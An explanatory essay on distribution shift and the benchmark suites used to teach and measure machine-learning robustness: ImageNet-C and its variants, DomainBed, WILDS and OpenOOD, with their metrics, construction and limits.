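# Distribution Shift Benchmark Suites in the Teaching of Machine Learning Robustness

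## Distribution shift, benchmark suites and the question about teaching

Machine learning models are often less accurate on data that differs from the data they were trained on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained on satellite images from several world regions to identify land use, such as a shopping mall or a school. The model was right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, a gap that a single average over all regions would hide.

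Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is later used on. Universities teach it in courses on robustness, the ability of a model to stay accurate when the data change. Some lecturers take their examples, datasets or project tasks from benchmark suites, which are packaged sets of datasets, splits, metrics and code for comparing methods. This is convenient, but students who learn about shift mainly through suite scores may come to think of it as a fixed list of perturbations.

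### Types of shift

Let x be an input, such as an image, and y its label, the answer the model should give. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair. Classical learning theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same joint distribution. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, define shift as a violation of this assumption in which the training distribution P_tr(X, Y) differs from the test distribution P_te(X, Y). Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and data from a different one are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

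The joint distribution factors in two ways, as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), where the bar means "given". The standard types of shift come from changing one factor and holding its partner fixed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lays them out in this way, with q for the factor that has changed:

- Covariate shift turns p(x)p(y|x) into q(x)p(y|x). The inputs look different, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a model learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons.
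- Label shift turns p(y)p(x|y) into q(y)p(x|y). The mix of answers changes while each answer looks as it did before. A disease becomes more common in winter, say, with the same symptoms.
- Concept shift turns p(x)p(y|x) into p(x)q(y|x). The same input now has a different answer. The slides for *Language for Distribution Shifts* (2025), a lecture at Columbia University, use rents: a one-bedroom flat averages $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh, so a model that never sees the city will be wrong in at least one of them.

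Whether a shift is a covariate shift or a concept shift affects what we can reasonably expect of a model. Under covariate shift, a good enough model could be right both before and after the shift, because the correct answer for each input stays the same. Under concept shift, a single fixed model may be unable to do this. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* gives an extreme example, a two-class task in which the inputs stay the same but the label probabilities swap, so the better a model was at the old task, the worse it is at the new one. According to the Columbia slides, choosing a remedy for shifts of this type requires first finding out why the distribution changed.

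The type of shift behind a real failure is rarely obvious. The same slides describe the Epic Sepsis Model, an early-warning system used in hundreds of US hospitals and built on data from 400,000 patients in three health systems. An outside evaluation by Wong and colleagues in 2021, which the slides summarize, found that it missed 67% of sepsis patients. The slides do not identify the cause. Patients elsewhere might differ in age, which would be covariate shift if age is one of the model's inputs. Or they might differ in something that no input records, such as genetics, which would show up as concept shift.

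The vocabulary is also imprecise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "label shift" both for a change in p(y) and for the appearance of a new class, which is a rather different problem because the classifier has no label for that class.

### Domains, unfamiliar inputs and open-ended novelty

Much of the research describes shift in terms of domains, which are labelled sources of data that researchers treat as single distributions, such as a hospital, a camera or a drawing style. Koh and colleagues write the training data as a weighted mix of domains, P_train = Σ q_d P_d, where q_d is the share of domain d. In domain generalization, the test domains do not overlap with the training domains. For example, researchers might train a tumour detector on data from some hospitals and test it on another. In subpopulation shift, every test domain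 already appears in training, but the shares differ, and researchers usually score the model on its worst domain. The satellite classifier involves both kinds of shift. According to the WILDS team's post on the Stanford AI Lab blog, its training images predate 2013 and its test images come from after 2016, so the period is new to the model but the regions are not.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes domain generalization, where the learner sees no data from the test domain, from domain adaptation, where it may see unlabelled data from that domain. Anyone designing a domain generalization method must therefore assume that some regularity in the training domains will also hold in the unseen one, and methods differ mostly in which regularity they rely on.

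In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the system should flag inputs it was not trained to handle instead of classifying them. If a digit classifier receives a photograph of a shoe, for example, none of its labels is correct. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with staying accurate when the style or setting changes but the classes remain the same, so each input still has a correct label.

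Another kind of change is open-ended novelty, which nobody specified when they built the model or its test. SAIL-ON, a US defence research programme on the subject, defined novel situations as ones that violate the stated or unstated assumptions in an agent's model of the world, according to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025).

A distribution shift can be a new instance of a known kind of change, or a new kind of change. Sara Beery, a computer scientist at MIT who helped build WILDS, told a class in autumn 2024 a story that illustrates the difference. The makers of a robot vacuum cleaner found that their machines were spreading dog mess across people's floors, so they collected a large and varied set of pictures of it. A customer replied that he wished they had also collected pictures of rugs, because his machine mistook black stripes for cliffs and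 would not cross them. Dog mess that looked unfamiliar would be a new instance of a change the engineers had anticipated, but the striped rug was a new kind. Similarly, another hospital is a new instance for a tumour detector already exposed to data from several, whereas a self-driving car stuck behind a truck loaded with stop signs, another of Beery's examples, is in a situation that probably no one had listed.

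This boundary depends on which kinds of shift have already been listed, and patterned floors join the known kinds once somebody has photographed enough rugs. The boundary also does not match the formal types of shift. Any change in the joint distribution is a change in p(x), in p(y|x) or in both, so an engineer can always classify the rug as covariate shift afterwards, but nobody would have known to photograph rugs just from knowing that category.

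### The suites

Before the suites, researchers mostly chose their own tests. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe a literature in which new algorithms appeared every year, each with its own datasets and its own rule for choosing the final model. A suite fixes those choices. It often comes with a leaderboard, a public or class-wide ranking of methods by their score. The shifts that a suite specifies in advance as test conditions are its listed shifts. Four suites recur in the teaching and research literature:

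- 2019: ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by applying 15 types of corruption, among them blur, snow and fog, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.
- July 2020: DomainBed, in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz put seven image datasets for domain generalization under one experimental procedure.
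- December 2020: WILDS, ten datasets with shifts that arise in applications, for instance between hospitals, wildlife cameras or countries.
- October 2022: OpenOOD, in which Yang and colleagues brought together nine benchmarks for detecting anomalies and unfamiliar inputs.

### Two views of what suites do

Those who favour suites point to problems in earlier robustness research. Martín Arjovsky, known for his work on learning across environments, complained on a podcast from the AI company Imbue (2021) that everyone was starting to solve robustness without a benchmark that showed it to be a problem. There were plenty of anecdotes about failures in deployed systems, but he wanted something on which he could test algorithms. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a common dataset would prevent shifting standards of evaluation and cherry-picked results, and Yang and colleagues observed that some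 detection methods were reported only on datasets where they did well. Koh and colleagues argued that a curated benchmark focuses a community's attention and makes systematic comparison possible.

These arguments are about research, but they also apply to teaching. A suite gives students a dataset to download, a performance gap to reproduce and a baseline to beat, whereas a general warning that the world changes gives them little to do. In her lecture, for example, Beery showed the class that a species classifier's macro F1, an accuracy score that gives each species equal weight, was about 16% lower on held-out wildlife cameras than on familiar ones.

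The opposing view is that benchmarks are incomplete. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, points out that researchers have traditionally used benchmarks both to compare methods and as an imperfect stand-in for the real world. He blames their incompleteness in this second role for models that learn shortcuts and then err on unfamiliar data. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, go further and argue that any enumerable set of transformations is by definition a closed world. On that view, adding more shifts to a suite still leaves it closed, and a student whose project ends when the score goes up has practised on the listed shifts and may mistake them for the whole subject.

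That last step is an inference. Groh writes about models and the people who build them. So do the critics in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, who argue that static test sets narrow the objectives of research. Students have different incentives, so applying this criticism to them requires separate evidence.

The builders of suites also acknowledge the suites' limits. Hendrycks and Dietterich aim for robustness to novel corruptions and discourage training on the ones in their benchmark. *BREEDS* (2020), which introduced a suite for unseen subpopulations, warns that no single benchmark can be comprehensive. Koh and colleagues chose shifts that a method might plausibly overcome, reasoning that no model can be expected to cope with arbitrary ones. The two sides therefore agree on much about the suites themselves. They still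 disagree about how many of these caveats carry over from papers to lecture slides and graded projects.

### Four claims inside the worry

The worry about teaching sounds like a single claim. It bundles four, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The question first assumes that courses rely on benchmark suites. Evidence for this would come from syllabuses, slides and assignments, and from how surveys and textbooks organize the subject. A quick look turns up mixed evidence. A lecture on domain adaptation at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County presents DomainBed and WILDS as the benchmark datasets for shift, and Beery (2026), in *Benchmarks & Evaluation*, introduces distribution shift in a lecture on benchmarking. But Hashimoto organizes *ML Under Distribution Shifts*, a graduate course at Stanford, by type of shift and family of methods, and uses no suite as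 a heading.

The worry also rests on the claim that suites cover only the shifts they list. This is almost trivially true, since a test set has to exist before anyone can score a model on it. The more serious questions are what the lists omit and whether domains held back today can represent those that will turn up later. The way each suite is built bears on the first question, and theory bears on the second. The omissions can be large. According to the Columbia slides, existing benchmarks for tabular data mostly contain covariate shift, yet concept shift was the main cause in 80% of 169 source-target pairs with a significant drop in performance. Those figures come from WhyShift, itself a benchmark of seven shifts, so a better list can fix at least this kind of omission.

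Only experiments can show whether success on listed shifts carries over to other shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. Koh and colleagues also cite a success, in which training with artificial blur improved accuracy on naturally blurry photographs. Some tests may be unable to reveal the problem they are meant to measure. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes "misspecified" benchmarks, on which a model that exploits every correlation in its training data still does well on the new data. A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of how the model will perform when one of those correlations breaks.

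The remaining claim is that students taught with benchmark suites form a narrower idea of distribution shift. Evidence for or against it has to come from classroom studies, ideally ones that ask students before and after a course how a model might fail in a setting that no suite covers, and compare their answers with those of students who learned the subject some other way. Experiments on models cannot settle the claim, and neither can syllabuses, because an instructor may rely heavily on suites and also use them to teach their limits. Slides from a University of Washington course, by ML Foundations (2021), include the question of whether benchmark results transfer across test distributions, and the Stanford schedule of Zrnic (2026) puts a lecture on the validity of benchmarks one week before the lecture on distribution shift. In Beery's class, one student objected that training against small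 image perturbations would not help a car recognize a pedestrian crosswalk, because nobody would model that change mathematically. The objection reflects a broad idea of shift, but one student's remark cannot show what students in general learn.

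## How ImageNet variants, DomainBed and WILDS measure robustness

A robustness score compares a model's results on familiar data with its results on changed data, so its meaning depends on what the test holds fixed. The ImageNet variants are test sets only. Researchers take a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and run it on new images of the same classes. DomainBed and WILDS also specify the training data, so researchers can compare training methods as well as finished models.

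### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich took the photographs in ImageNet's validation set and wrote programs that damage them. The object, the background and the correct label stay the same, so a model's extra errors on the damaged copies come from the damage. The 15 corruptions belong to four families:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
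- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 test conditions. The mildest are barely noticeable, and the strongest leave little of the picture. The programs also vary the damage within a level, for example by drawing a new fog cloud for every photograph. The builders stored the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so photographs with other corruptions, such as added noise, also have slight compression damage.

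Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions because it would make a model look more robust than it is. They allow training with other distortions and ask anyone who does use the 15 to say so. The benchmark includes four extra corruptions for tuning, one from each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Because the tuning set covers every family in the test, a researcher who tunes on Gaussian blur and then tests on defocus blur is checking a new instance of a known kind of change.

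The main score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. It starts from top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong. For each corruption c, the researcher adds up the network's error E at the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

mCE = (1/15) Σ_c CE(c)

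Some corruptions are harder than others, as fog often obscures an object more than a change in brightness does. Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts the corruptions on a common scale, though Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any other baseline would also work. An mCE of 100% therefore means that a network does about as badly as AlexNet, not that every answer is wrong.

The invented example below uses only two corruptions to show what information can be lost in averaging. Its error rates are averaged over the five severities, which gives the same ratios as summing them.

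| | Noise | Fog | Mean of the two ratios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, error | 80% | 60% | |
| Model A, error | 40% | 54% | |
| Model A, ratio to AlexNet | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Model B, error | 56% | 42% | |
| Model B, ratio to AlexNet | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The two models tie at 70%, but in fog model A is hardly better than AlexNet. B is the better choice for a camera in a foggy harbour, and A for one in a dark warehouse. The tie also depends on dividing by AlexNet's error rates. Without that division, A has the lower average error rate, at 47% against 49%. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), a paper on a training method for image classifiers, gives both kinds of average. It also notes that researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, so published mCE values are not always strictly comparable.

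Summing over severities loses information in the same way. A network with errors of 20%, 20%, 20%, 60% and 80% has the same total as one with 40% at every level, although the first performs well at the three lowest severities and fails at the two highest.

Real networks also vary in how well they handle different corruptions. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has an mCE of 76.7%, with ratios from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur. SqueezeNet makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs, yet its mCE is 104.4%, in part because its ratio for JPEG compression is 134%. The paper lists all 15 ratios for each network, so readers can see this variation.

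The equal weights are also a simplification. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's expected accuracy over corruptions, each weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the real world. The mCE gives snow and JPEG compression the same weight, although their relative frequency differs between images from a ski resort and images on a photo-sharing site.

A second score, the Relative mCE, measures how much a network deteriorates. It first subtracts the error on clean photographs, for the network and for AlexNet alike:

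Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean]

ResNet-50 does much better than AlexNet on the mCE, but its Relative mCE is 105.0%. It makes fewer errors on corrupted images mostly because it makes fewer errors on all images, and corruption reduces its accuracy slightly more than it reduces AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption in itself had barely changed between the two designs. A lecturer who shows only the mCE will therefore make robustness seem to have improved more from AlexNet to ResNet than one who shows both scores. The scores can also distinguish networks with similar accuracy on clean images. DenseNet-121 has a slightly higher error on clean images than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%), but does better on both the mCE (73.4%) and the Relative mCE (92.8%).

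The same paper introduced ImageNet-P, which measures the stability of a network's predictions instead of their accuracy. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames with tiny changes, such as a slow tilt or a gradual change of scale, and the benchmark measures how often the network's top prediction changes. On the scale sequences, the top prediction of ResNet-18, a small network, changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

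### ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A

ImageNet-C alters existing photographs, but the next three test sets consist mostly of newly collected images, so the object, background and composition change along with the property each set is meant to test.

ImageNet's creators told annotators to accept only photographs and exclude paintings and drawings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R (ImageNet-Renditions), which instead contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The team found images mainly by searching Flickr for object names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery", "tattoo" and "toy". Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk selected the images that showed the object, and graduate students then checked the labels by hand. The team used only 200 of the 1,000 classes partly because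 renditions of some objects, such as strawberries, are easier to find than renditions of others, such as radiators, and partly because annotators couldn't reasonably be expected to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier.

The score is again top-1 error, which researchers compare with the error on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of the photographs and 63.9% of the renditions, a gap of 56 percentage points. The gap alone can mislead. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered to fool it, reduced the gap to 43.5 points even though it raised the error on renditions to 68.6%, because it raised the error on photographs even more, to 25.1%.

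The comparison also assumes that the network was trained only on photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains renditions, so ImageNet-R is no longer clearly out-of-distribution for a network trained on a billion Instagram images. The shift that a test set represents therefore depends on the model's training data, even if the test files stay the same.

Renditions differ from photographs in many ways, so the same paper adds two datasets in which less changes at a time. In StreetView StoreFronts, the training images show shops in the United States, Canada and Mexico, photographed in 2019 with a new camera system. Each of the four shifted test sets changes one of these attributes. Two use earlier years, one uses France and one uses an older camera. DeepFashion Remixed does the same for the size, visibility, viewpoint and zoom of clothes. These datasets would be better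 than ImageNet-R for teaching students to find the cause of a drop in accuracy, although ImageNet-R is easier to show on a slide.

ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes but only one style. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and limited the results to black and white. They started with 100 results per class, deleted the irrelevant ones by hand and aimed for 50, the same number per class as in the ImageNet validation set. Where too few remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so some of the 50,000 images are near-duplicates. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from an earlier collection, apparently this one, with the mirrored copies removed, so results on the two sets are not fully independent evidence.

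AlexNet identified 12.0% of the sketches correctly, against 56.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests. Wang and colleagues' method, which discourages a network from relying on small patches of texture, raised the figure to 13.1%. Models with similar accuracy can still make many different errors. When Wang and colleagues compared the answers image by image, both networks were right on 5,025 images, AlexNet alone on another 1,098, and the new network alone on 1,617. The new network recognized a stethoscope that AlexNet had taken for a hook, but it also mistook keyboards with missing keys for crossword puzzles.

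ImageNet-A consists of ordinary, unaltered photographs, and its builders used a model's failures to choose them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, describe the procedure:

1. They downloaded images for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people post pictures of wildlife.
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each image. They deleted the image if either version classified any crop correctly, or gave the right class more than 15% confidence.
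3. They limited each type of confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, to 15 cases, so that a few common mistakes would not dominate.
4. They picked clear pictures of a single object by hand.

ImageNet-A has 7,500 images. Its dragonfly class began with 81,413 candidates. The filter left 8,925, a limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and the final selection has 80. Humans can still recognize most of the images in the dataset, and "Natural Adversarial Examples" estimates graduate students' accuracy at about 90%. The classifiers' mistakes are often bizarre. In pictures of one swimming alligator, their predictions included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

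ResNet-50 does badly on ImageNet-A because the dataset was filtered to keep only images that ResNet-50 got wrong. DenseNet-121, which had no part in the filtering, got about 2% right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal images of these classes. The networks evidently share weaknesses. But the 2% doesn't estimate DenseNet-121's accuracy on natural photographs in general, because the filter removed the easy ones, including about 89% of the downloaded dragonfly pictures. Students who see the accuracy without the filtering steps could easily mistake ImageNet-A for a representative sample.

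### DomainBed

The ImageNet variants test models trained on data from one large source, whereas DomainBed uses training data from several domains. DomainBed's central procedure is leave-one-domain-out testing. For example, its PACS dataset contains images from seven classes in four styles, each treated as a domain: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A researcher trains a model on three styles, tests it on the fourth and repeats this until every style has been the test domain.

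With ordinary training, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on art paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. The PACS score is the average of the four, 85.7%. Like the mCE, it combines results that differ widely. Wang and colleagues observe that sketches are the only domain without colour, so a network that has learned from the other three to rely on colour will do badly on them. Accuracy on photographs is probably so high because the network had already trained on ImageNet before it saw PACS. Photographs are therefore an unseen test domain only in the sense that the three PACS training domains contain none.

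DomainBed has seven datasets. Two consist of altered handwritten digits from MNIST. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by 0° to 75°, and Colored MNIST gives them colours whose relation to the label changes between domains. The others are PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations. People know in advance which features should carry over in the two digit datasets, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out solutions that use this knowledge, such as training on rotated copies, but they consider it sensible to use knowledge of the world with natural images.

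Colored MNIST is the only one of DomainBed's seven datasets in which the domain affects the true relation between image and label. In the others, the pictures look different across domains, but a picture of a dog is still labeled as a dog. DomainBed is thus mostly a test of covariate shift, with one artificial case of concept shift. It has no natural cases comparable to rents that differ between Manhattan and Pittsburgh or a medical definition that changes.

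The first version of DomainBed, from July 2020, had nine algorithms, and the version presented at ICLR 2021 had fourteen. Both had the same number of datasets, and both require a lot of computation. For every algorithm and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, which are choices made before training, such as the learning rate. They then repeated the entire study three times with new random choices, because one method might otherwise beat another only through a lucky search. Testing a single algorithm on PACS therefore takes at least 240 networks (4 test domains × 20 settings × 3 repetitions), and the first version of the study required 45,900 in all. A student who trains each method once on PACS uses the same data but does not reproduce the hyperparameter search or the repetitions.

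Under this procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM) performed about as well as the specialized algorithms. ERM is ordinary training that minimizes average error on the pooled training data. The results of such comparisons depend, however, on the rule for choosing the final model.

### WILDS

In the WILDS paper, Koh and colleagues consider earlier tests useful but too artificial to stand alone. They say synthetic shifts, such as those in ImageNet-C and Colored MNIST, allow clean experiments because each isolates a well-defined change. They place PACS in a similar group because few applications require a model to learn from cartoons and then work on photographs. They warn that such shifts do not generally resemble those in deployment, and that a method that helps with one kind of shift may fail on another.

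The WILDS datasets had to meet three criteria. First, the shift had to cause a substantial drop in the performance of standard models. Second, experts in the application had to agree that the split between training and test data, and the score, reflected a real problem. Third, the data had to offer "leverage", meaning information from which a method could learn to cope with the shift. In practice, this means training data from several domains, with each example labeled by its source.

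The table lists the ten datasets and their results under ordinary training, taken from the July 2021 version of the paper. Scores are percentages, except PovertyMap's, which are correlations. "Both" marks datasets that test models on unseen domains and also measure whether they do well in every group.

| Dataset | Task | Domain label | Setting | Score | In-distribution | Shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
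| iWildCam | Animal species in photographs | Camera | Domain generalization | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Domain generalization | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batch | Domain generalization | Average accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Biological activity of molecules | Structural scaffold | Domain generalization | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
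| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads in field images | Imaging session | Domain generalization | Average accuracy per session | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Demographic group mentioned | Subpopulation shift | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | Year and region | Both | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area from satellite images | Country, urban or rural | Both | Lower of urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |
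| Amazon | Star ratings of reviews | Reviewer | Both | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Next token of program code | Code repository | Both | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Researchers in domain generalization usually average results over the test data, whereas worst-group scoring counts only the lowest group result. The satellite classifier's worst-group score is its 32.8% accuracy in Africa. (The 32.3% in the table is an average over repeated runs.) Raising its accuracy in the Americas from 55.3% to 70% would not change that score.

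Worst-group scoring has two drawbacks. First, the worst group is often small, so its score varies more from run to run. On CivilComments, the standard deviation is 3.6 points for the worst group, compared with 0.1 for the average. Second, someone has to name the groups beforehand. CivilComments labels eight identities, including female, Muslim and Black, and the score does not penalize a model for treating comments about any other group unfairly.

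The meaning of the in-distribution column differs from row to row. Koh and colleagues use wheat detection to illustrate the problem. Suppose a model trained on European fields does worse on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, the heads there are harder for any model to detect, and part of the drop would remain even after training on local data. To isolate the effect of the shift, they compare two models on the same test images, one trained only on the original domains and the other trained on data that also includes some from the test domains. They call this the mixed-to-test comparison.

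On FMoW, the land-use dataset, adding images from the later test years to the training data raises worst-region accuracy from 32.3% to 48.6%, so the later images are not simply harder. Koh and colleagues found the gap between regions only when they tested on images from later years. The low score in Africa therefore depends on both region and period, and a lecture that presents it purely as a regional disparity leaves out the effect of time.

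For Camelyon17, the table has only the weaker comparison, between images from the training hospitals and images from a new one. The CivilComments row compares the average with the worst group on the same test data. The 23-point and 36-point gaps in these rows therefore measure different things, and ranking the ten shifts by gap size would be misleading.

WILDS also required each shift to cause a performance drop, which excluded real shifts that did little or no harm. For object recognition in the driving scenes of BDD100K, WILDS reports no substantial drops across weather, times of day and locations, though it suggests that harder driving tasks would probably suffer more. Many shifts between product categories and years in Amazon and Yelp reviews had only modest effects. WILDS also excludes data on police stops in New York, where accuracy differed widely by race and place. Training on just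 the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences, so distribution shift was not their cause. These rejected cases would be useful in a classroom, because students who see only the ten official datasets never have to ask whether a shift hurts performance or whether a performance gap comes from a shift.

The third criterion excludes changes that can't be anticipated from the training data. Koh and colleagues mention an abrupt change in how doctors carry out a clinical procedure, which is hard to turn into a fair benchmark for this reason. They also leave out feedback loops, in which a model alters the data it will later receive, as a recommendation system does. Both happen in practice, so although WILDS is more realistic than PACS, its shifts are an unrepresentative sample of what can happen after deployment.

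### Unlabelled data, leaderboards and overfitting in WILDS

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) examines whether unlabelled data can help when a model is used in a new setting. A hospital that buys a tumour detector, for example, has plenty of its own slides but few with a pathologist's labels. The update, WILDS 2.0, adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. It leaves out Py150, where the label is the next piece of code and so comes with every example, and RxRx1, for which unlabelled data are not typically available. Where possible, the unlabelled examples come from the test domains, which turns the task from domain generalization into domain adaptation.

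Sagawa and colleagues tested three groups of methods. Some penalize differences between a model's internal representations of the domains. In self-training, a model labels the new examples itself and then learns from its own labels. In self-supervised pre-training, the network first learns from a task that needs no labels, such as predicting hidden words. Most of these methods did no better than ERM, which ignores the unlabelled data, and some did worse. The only clear successes were on two image datasets:

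- On Camelyon17, ERM reached 82.0% at the new hospital. Noisy Student, a form of self-training, reached 86.7%, and a pre-training method called SwAV reached 91.4%.
- On FMoW, worst-region accuracy rose from 34.8% with ERM to 37.8% with Noisy Student and 36.3% with SwAV.

The original table could not settle whether models did worse on Camelyon17's new hospital because of the shift or because its slides were harder. SwAV reached 91.4% on those slides, so they cannot be much harder in themselves, and most of the original drop must have come from the shift.

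Not all of the improvement on Camelyon17 came from unlabelled data. Without data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of images, ERM reached only 70.8%. Augmentation alone raised this to 82.0%, more than half of the way to SwAV's result. The alterations included random changes of colour, which imitate the differences in tissue staining between hospitals. The developers knew to expect this kind of change and could simulate it. The technique could not be used on text or molecules, for which such alterations are less well developed, and it had no effect on PovertyMap.

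All but one of the same implementations beat ERM on a standard test in which a model learns from photographs and then classifies sketches, so faulty code does not seem to explain the failures. The added images also contained useful information. When Sagawa and colleagues gave ERM the true labels for the extra FMoW data, worst-region accuracy rose to 58.7%. Without those labels, the methods could not extract most of that information.

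Some of these scores also vary widely between runs. The standard deviation across repeated runs of ERM on Camelyon17 was 7.4 points, larger than the difference between ERM and Noisy Student. A student who trains each method once could easily find the opposite ranking, and if an instructor graded projects by rank on a class leaderboard, the grades would depend partly on the random seed.

The labelled data and metrics did not change in WILDS 2.0, so the WILDS home page describes all earlier results as directly comparable, but the baseline scores have changed. On CivilComments, ERM scores 56.0% in the July 2021 paper and 66.6% in the version 2.0 paper, which uses a class-balanced form of ERM for this dataset. On Camelyon17, the ERM score rose from 70.3% to 82.0%, mainly because of augmentation. Someone who compares a new method from one paper with the baseline from the other could report a gain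 of ten points that has nothing to do with the method.

Koh and colleagues set rules for the public leaderboards to keep comparisons fair. The main leaderboard is for training algorithms that use the standard models and no outside data, and a separate one takes entries with new architectures or additional pre-training. Developers are asked to report in-distribution results too, so that readers can tell whether a model has become more robust or just more accurate everywhere. They are also asked to make all choices on separate validation domains and to use the test domains only for the final evaluation. This matters most for Camelyon17, whose shifted test set comes from a single hospital. Anyone who submits many variants and keeps the best may end up with a model that suits that hospital, and nobody could tell from the score whether it would do equally well at another.

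## How OpenOOD measures the detection of unfamiliar inputs

The ImageNet variants, DomainBed and WILDS score a model's answers, whereas OpenOOD scores how well a system recognizes inputs for which every available answer is wrong. One of its main datasets is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. A classifier trained on it needs a second component to flag a picture of an apple as unfamiliar. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the paper on the suite's second version, that an ideal system should tell whether an input belongs to any known class and, if it does, classify it correctly. OpenOOD's main scores measure only how well a system tells known classes from unknown ones.

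Robust classification and the detection of unfamiliar inputs can conflict. Fog in a photograph of a dog should not change a robust classifier's answer, but a detector that reacts to anything unusual will flag the picture. Papers on detection therefore distinguish semantic shift, in which new classes appear, from covariate shift, such as the added fog.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a formal definition of OOD data, which they noticed earlier papers lacked. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the familiar distribution has almost none. By this definition, pictures of cars are OOD for a classifier of animals, but data from a hospital with somewhat older patients are not, even though their distribution has shifted.

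### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold. The basic score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class k, the logit z_k, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(y = k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

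MSP(x) = max_k p(y = k | x)

If a three-class network outputs logits of 9, 7 and 7, the probabilities are about 79%, 11% and 11%, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is about 79%. A system with a threshold of 70% would accept the input and return the first class, while one with a threshold of 90% would flag the input as unfamiliar.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 3, 1 and 1 also give an MSP of 79%, even though the network responded much more weakly. The maximum logit score keeps this difference in strength because it uses the 9 or the 3 directly. KNN, for "k nearest neighbours", uses the features instead of the logits. Features are the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. KNN measures how far an image's features lie from those of the most similar training images.

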